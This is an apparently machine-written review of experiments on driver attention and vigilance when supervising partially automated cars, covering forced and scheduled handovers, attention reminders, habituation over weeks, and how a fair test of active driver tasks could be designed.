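The forced drive had the best average because the car steered 76% of the time. But at the worst moment of a typical forced drive, the middle of the car was outside the five-metre-wide lane. The simulator made this worse, because the steering wheel didn't turn while the car was steering, and the car's steering jumped to match the wheel at each handover.

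Forced handovers resemble what many production cars do when a driver ignores warnings. In this experiment, they didn't deter people from looking away, since people seemed to do so slightly more than in the manual drive. People looked away most in the backup drive, where the car compensated for their inattention. The road was empty and had no hazards, so the experiment couldn't show which hazards they would have missed.

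The 2020 experiment with the tree and the motorcycle did include hazards, and also tested backup steering. The 51 people who drove with some form of backup were distracted 54% of the time, compared with 75% for those who supervised the automated car. But they hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while the 12 people who drove without automation hit nothing. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to faults in their simulated system. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the car. Shared control would suit that situation better, because the driver can overpower the motor without waiting for a handover.

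Backup steering has the person drive, which removes most of the supervising. That makes it a strong remedy for inattention, but owners who bought a car to steer for them may not want it.

### Taking turns on a schedule

Scheduled turns preserve more of the automation. The best evidence that they improve supervision comes from flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people watch for failures in an automated engine-monitoring task while they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand. For the first 40 minutes, everyone detected the failures poorly.

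One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring badly did so, and a third group never did. After the automation came back on, the first two groups detected significantly more failures. The benefit outlasted the ten minutes of manual work, whereas in the 2009 trivia experiment it ended when the game did. I find this encouraging, but these people had two other tasks competing for their attention, while a supervising driver on an empty motorway may have none.

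Turns can also be too short. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995), six pilots shared a tracking task with an automated system, swapping every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots also managed fuel and watched a set of lights and gauges. Their ratings of time pressure and mental effort varied with the length of the cycle, but the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08).

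The paper concludes that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks, but the evidence for this is thin. The pilots tracked more accurately with 15-second cycles than with 60-second ones, and cycle length had no reliable effect on the other two tasks. The paper's warning about automatic triggers is more convincing. If a system takes over whenever the person is overloaded, and resuming control is itself hard work, each return to manual control can trigger automation again, and control may switch back and forth.

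*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also identifies the cost of handovers as the main obstacle to alternating control over the long term. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured that cost on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. The automation was Level 3, so drivers were free to look away. On one drive it switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In both cases, the driver steered for at least a minute before it came back on. (The paper reports 46 participants, missing data for 12 of them and results for 37, which doesn't add up.)

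Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after either kind of handover. At 70 mph, the car covers more than a kilometre in that time. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the handover had come on schedule, and their gaze was steadier too. Merat and her co-authors attribute the difference to predictability, but the other handovers always came when drivers had been looking away, which could also explain it.

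With the gaze trigger, about half of the drivers had learned by the third handover to keep the automation on by looking near the centre of the road. This does not show that they were also thinking about the road.

Merat and her co-authors don't consider regular handovers a very practical way to keep drivers involved. If drivers had one manual minute after every six automated ones, the 40 seconds they need to settle down would take up more than half of their manual driving time. In a ten-minute manual spell, like the one in the flight simulator, it would take up only 7%. Since most of the vigilance decrement happens in the first 15 minutes, a sensible schedule to test would be 15 minutes of automation followed by ten of manual driving.

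An owner on that schedule would still do 40% of the driving. A company testing its software would have a different problem, because its engineers couldn't observe how the software controls the car during the driver's turns. They could learn something from shadow driving during those turns, but less than from letting the software drive.

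## When drivers answer, look and still fail to act

A driver can watch the road, hold the wheel and answer every question correctly, yet still expect the car to deal with whatever happens next. A task that holds drivers' attention on the first day may also become a reflex by the end of the month as they get used to it. Most experiments on active tasks have addressed neither problem. The best evidence comes from research on two simpler measures, reminders to look at the road and checks for a hand on the wheel.

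### A rubbish bag in the lane

Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers, all employees of Volvo Cars. Each driver supervised a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After the Volvo had driven itself nearly faultlessly for half an hour, the car in front steered round an obstacle about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The obstacle was an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. An observant driver could also have glimpsed it from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it.

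| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | The car can drive the whole route, but please supervise it | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | A half-hour class on the car's limits, including obstacles that it does not detect |
| Reminders | None | To look at the road | To look at the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel |
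| If the driver did nothing | The car braked in time | The car hit the obstacle | The car hit the obstacle |
| Drivers who hit it | None | 5 (31%) | 16 (27%) |

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake.

Reminders largely solved the problem of drivers looking away from the road. In the second experiment, an observer in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a message whenever the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. Nobody in that experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for those without.

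Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments (28%) hit the obstacle. With a sample this size, the true rate could be from about 19% to 39%.

Holding the wheel made no detectable difference to whether drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers with the hands-on reminder crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. Of the nine who crashed despite the reminder, seven had their hands on the wheel beforehand. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

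### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues explain the crashes as an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly expected the car to brake or steer. One said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. If this explanation is right, half an hour of smooth driving shaped drivers' expectations more than a class that had warned them about this kind of failure.

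Drivers gave the ratings and interviews after the event, though, and people who have just watched their car hit a bag have a reason to say they trusted it. Something other than trust may explain some of the crashes.

In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. The other ten who crashed, and all five who crashed in the second experiment, kept their eyes on the road throughout those five seconds.

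Others may have looked at the obstacle without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Ten of the 21 said they had not noticed it until the car in front moved aside, although they had been looking at the road when the obstacle was visible from the bend. Victor and colleagues think the drivers were paying attention but predicting wrongly, though they accept that this remains to be tested.

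Three seconds is also a short time, and 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they realised too late that they needed to act. But 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake uses up the three seconds, so lack of time and mistaken expectations may be parts of the same explanation.

The setting probably encouraged participants to wait. Two test leaders rode along, one of them as a backup driver, and some participants thought that hitting the obstacle would not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had deliberately done nothing. Nobody drove the same route manually, so the experiments can't show how many manual drivers would have hit the obstacle, although it seems unlikely that 28% of alert ones would have.

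Seeing the car make a mistake did not solve the problem either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Five drivers still hit the bag 15 minutes later. But the car returned to its lane by itself if the driver did nothing, which may have taught drivers that they did not need to step in.

Which of these explanations is right matters for active tasks. If drivers looked without noticing, asking them to name what is ahead should help. If they noticed but expected the car to cope, they could correctly answer "a rubbish bag" and still hit it.

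A confidence rating might reveal the false expectation, but a scheduled one would usually come too late. Asking drivers "Who brakes if something is lying in the lane?" during the drive might be better. For most drivers, the class had covered the same point between a day and two weeks earlier, and it did not prevent the crashes. A reminder at the wheel could work better than the class, but that is a guess.

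### A month with Autopilot

A single surprise after half an hour reveals little about habits. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) instead followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a borrowed 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked drivers' attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel and a few other inputs, such as use of the scroll buttons.

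The first-stage reminder was a silent icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, usually for about 15 seconds, the reminders escalated, ending with a lockout from Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Nudging the wheel before the lockout stopped the sequence.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, 98% of which never got past the first stage.

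| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers triggered a first-stage reminder about every three miles but were much less likely to let it escalate. Around those reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in the first week, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving was nine points higher. Once a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner.

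Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the sequence and used the gaps for other activities. IIHS president David Harkey suggests in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that such systems can train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel".

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Some escalations in the first week may have happened because newcomers missed a small grey icon, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The analysis covered only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, not whole trips. In those periods, the share of time drivers spent looking off the road rose by nine percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's display fell by eight, so the share spent looking at the road can't have changed much.

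In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. When reminders so often go to people who are already complying, drivers learn to satisfy the sensor. While the first-stage reminder was showing, the share of time drivers looked at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mainly because they were looking at the display. An active task that puts a question on a screen could also draw their eyes from the road.

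### Distraction over weeks in a Volvo

For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people Volvo S90s with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks each. They measured how often drivers on motorways and similar roads were eating, grooming, holding a phone or using the car's controls. Volvo dealers updated the software twice, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after an update that made lane centring more continuous, and group C after another that made the hands-on reminders more noticeable.

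| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of time distracted, weeks 1–2** | | | |
| Manual driving | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| **Share of time distracted, weeks 3–4** | | | |
| Manual driving | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| **Total hours of Pilot Assist** | | | |
| Weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

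Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted. This is weak evidence of growing complacency, because the later figures come from a total of one hour of driving by ten people in group A and about 36 minutes by ten people in group B. Group C supplied most of the data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

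IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports a similar increase, more than threefold after corrections to the data. This figure comes from an earlier analysis of group A, so it is not independent confirmation.

Group C's cars had more noticeable reminders, but group C also drove more on motorways, and its training put more emphasis on the benefits of automation. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show that the reminders failed or backfired.

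In a different project, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*) studied people who were new to partial automation. In the first session, they paid more attention to their surroundings with automation on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks, their attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler type of highway. Their brain recordings showed no matching fall in workload or engagement, so the size of the change may depend on the measure.

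### Whether prompts keep working

The most direct test of whether prompts lose their effect over time lasted only three hours. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, a report for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) had 56 people supervise a partially automated Cadillac on a test track for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter kept giving them emails to write and things to look up on a tablet. One group got a prompt after looking away for two seconds, another after seven seconds, and a third got none. Each prompt began with a light, then added a vibrating seat after five seconds and sound after another five.

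Average reaction times to the prompts rose from about 2.4 seconds in the first session to about 3.3 in the third. (The report's third-session figures are almost identical for both groups, including the number of prompts and the slowest response, so one set may be a copying error.) Some people began to ignore the early stages of the prompts, and a few ignored even the sound until they had finished what they were doing. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people got used to the prompts because nothing was wrong with the car when they appeared, much as drivers ignore a low-fuel light when they know they have some miles left.

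The experimenters also made the car drift out of its lane without warning, with the prompts switched off during the drift. In 23 of 49 of these silent drifts, the experimenter had to tell the driver to steer, compared with 1 of 54 drifts that came with an alert. In the first session, people who had been receiving prompts reacted to a silent drift faster than those who had not, but this advantage was not statistically reliable in later sessions. The response to silent drifts is the most important outcome, but there were only about five per group in each session, so the results only hint that the benefit wore off.

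Tesla's drivers became better at stopping reminders from escalating, while the drivers on the test track became slower to respond to prompts. These findings may be consistent, because both groups seem to have learned the least that their system would accept. Drivers who ignored Autopilot's reminders could lose the system for the rest of the trip, but ignoring the early prompts on the track had no consequences.

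### What carries over to active tasks

None of these studies tested trivia, questions about the road or confidence ratings. Reminders also differ from most active tasks because they usually appear when the driver shows signs of inattention, whereas a quiz requires answers however attentive the driver is.

The evidence on habituation applies best to tasks with one repeated response, such as pressing a button or saying "99". A trivia question changes every time, so drivers can't answer it out of habit, as they can nudge the wheel, though they may get bored with it. Expectation mismatch is a broader problem, because a driver can enjoy the quiz, stay wide awake and still be wrong about what the car will do. Cooperative steering may help by keeping the driver in the habit of acting, which is why Victor and colleagues suggest more research on shared control.

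These failures suggest three features for an active task, although no experiment has tested them together. One is unpredictable timing. A driver who gets a question exactly every five minutes knows that nearly five free minutes follow each answer. With random timing, the driver can't use the time since the last question to predict the next. But if random questions average one every five minutes, the chance of one arriving during a ten-second look at a phone is still only about 3%, or 15% if they average one a minute.

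A driver who is looking away when a question comes could also just glance up and answer it. The questions therefore have to be ones the driver can answer only by having already watched the road, such as "What kind of vehicle just overtook us?" Four possible answers would reduce the chance of guessing correctly to 25%. However, such questions load the driver's memory, and memory load made professional truck drivers perform worse in the 2008 comparison of alertness tasks.

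The answers should also affect how the car drives. After a wrong or missing answer, the car could leave a larger gap or, if the driver kept failing, slow down and end the automation. Tesla's lockouts became rarer over the month, which is consistent with drivers trying to avoid them, but the same drivers were taking their hands off the wheel more. Penalties make drivers do what the system requires, so it has to require something useful. The car's response also needs care, because drivers will learn to expect the car to brake if it does so whenever they miss a hazard.

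Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting reminders to each driver, for example by escalating sooner for someone who keeps lapsing. An active task could do the same by asking that driver more questions. This might narrow the gaps between tasks, but it could make an already overloaded driver worse.

### What a fair test must measure

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, calls for longer studies on real roads, with adequate samples and comparison groups. A test of an active task should compare automated driving with the task to the same automation without it, and ideally to manual driving too.

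The most important measure is whether drivers brake or steer in time when the car fails without warning, since looking at the hazard or naming it is not enough. Such a test needs many drivers because each can be surprised only once. If a task cut the crash rate from 28% to 14%, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers also need to record where drivers look throughout the drive, because glances just after a question about the road are weak evidence of where drivers look between tasks. They should count long looks away as well as measuring the average, since a driver who glances up after every question may still look at a phone for 20 seconds at a time.

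Finally, the test has to last for weeks, with enough use of the system for habits to form. Groups A and B in the Volvo study show why researchers should set a minimum number of hours with the system on, and all three groups show why the software should stay the same. Drivers could use the task on ordinary trips and face the surprise failure on a test track, half of them on the first day and half after a month. Each driver would still face only one failure, and comparing the two halves would show whether the task's effect had worn off.
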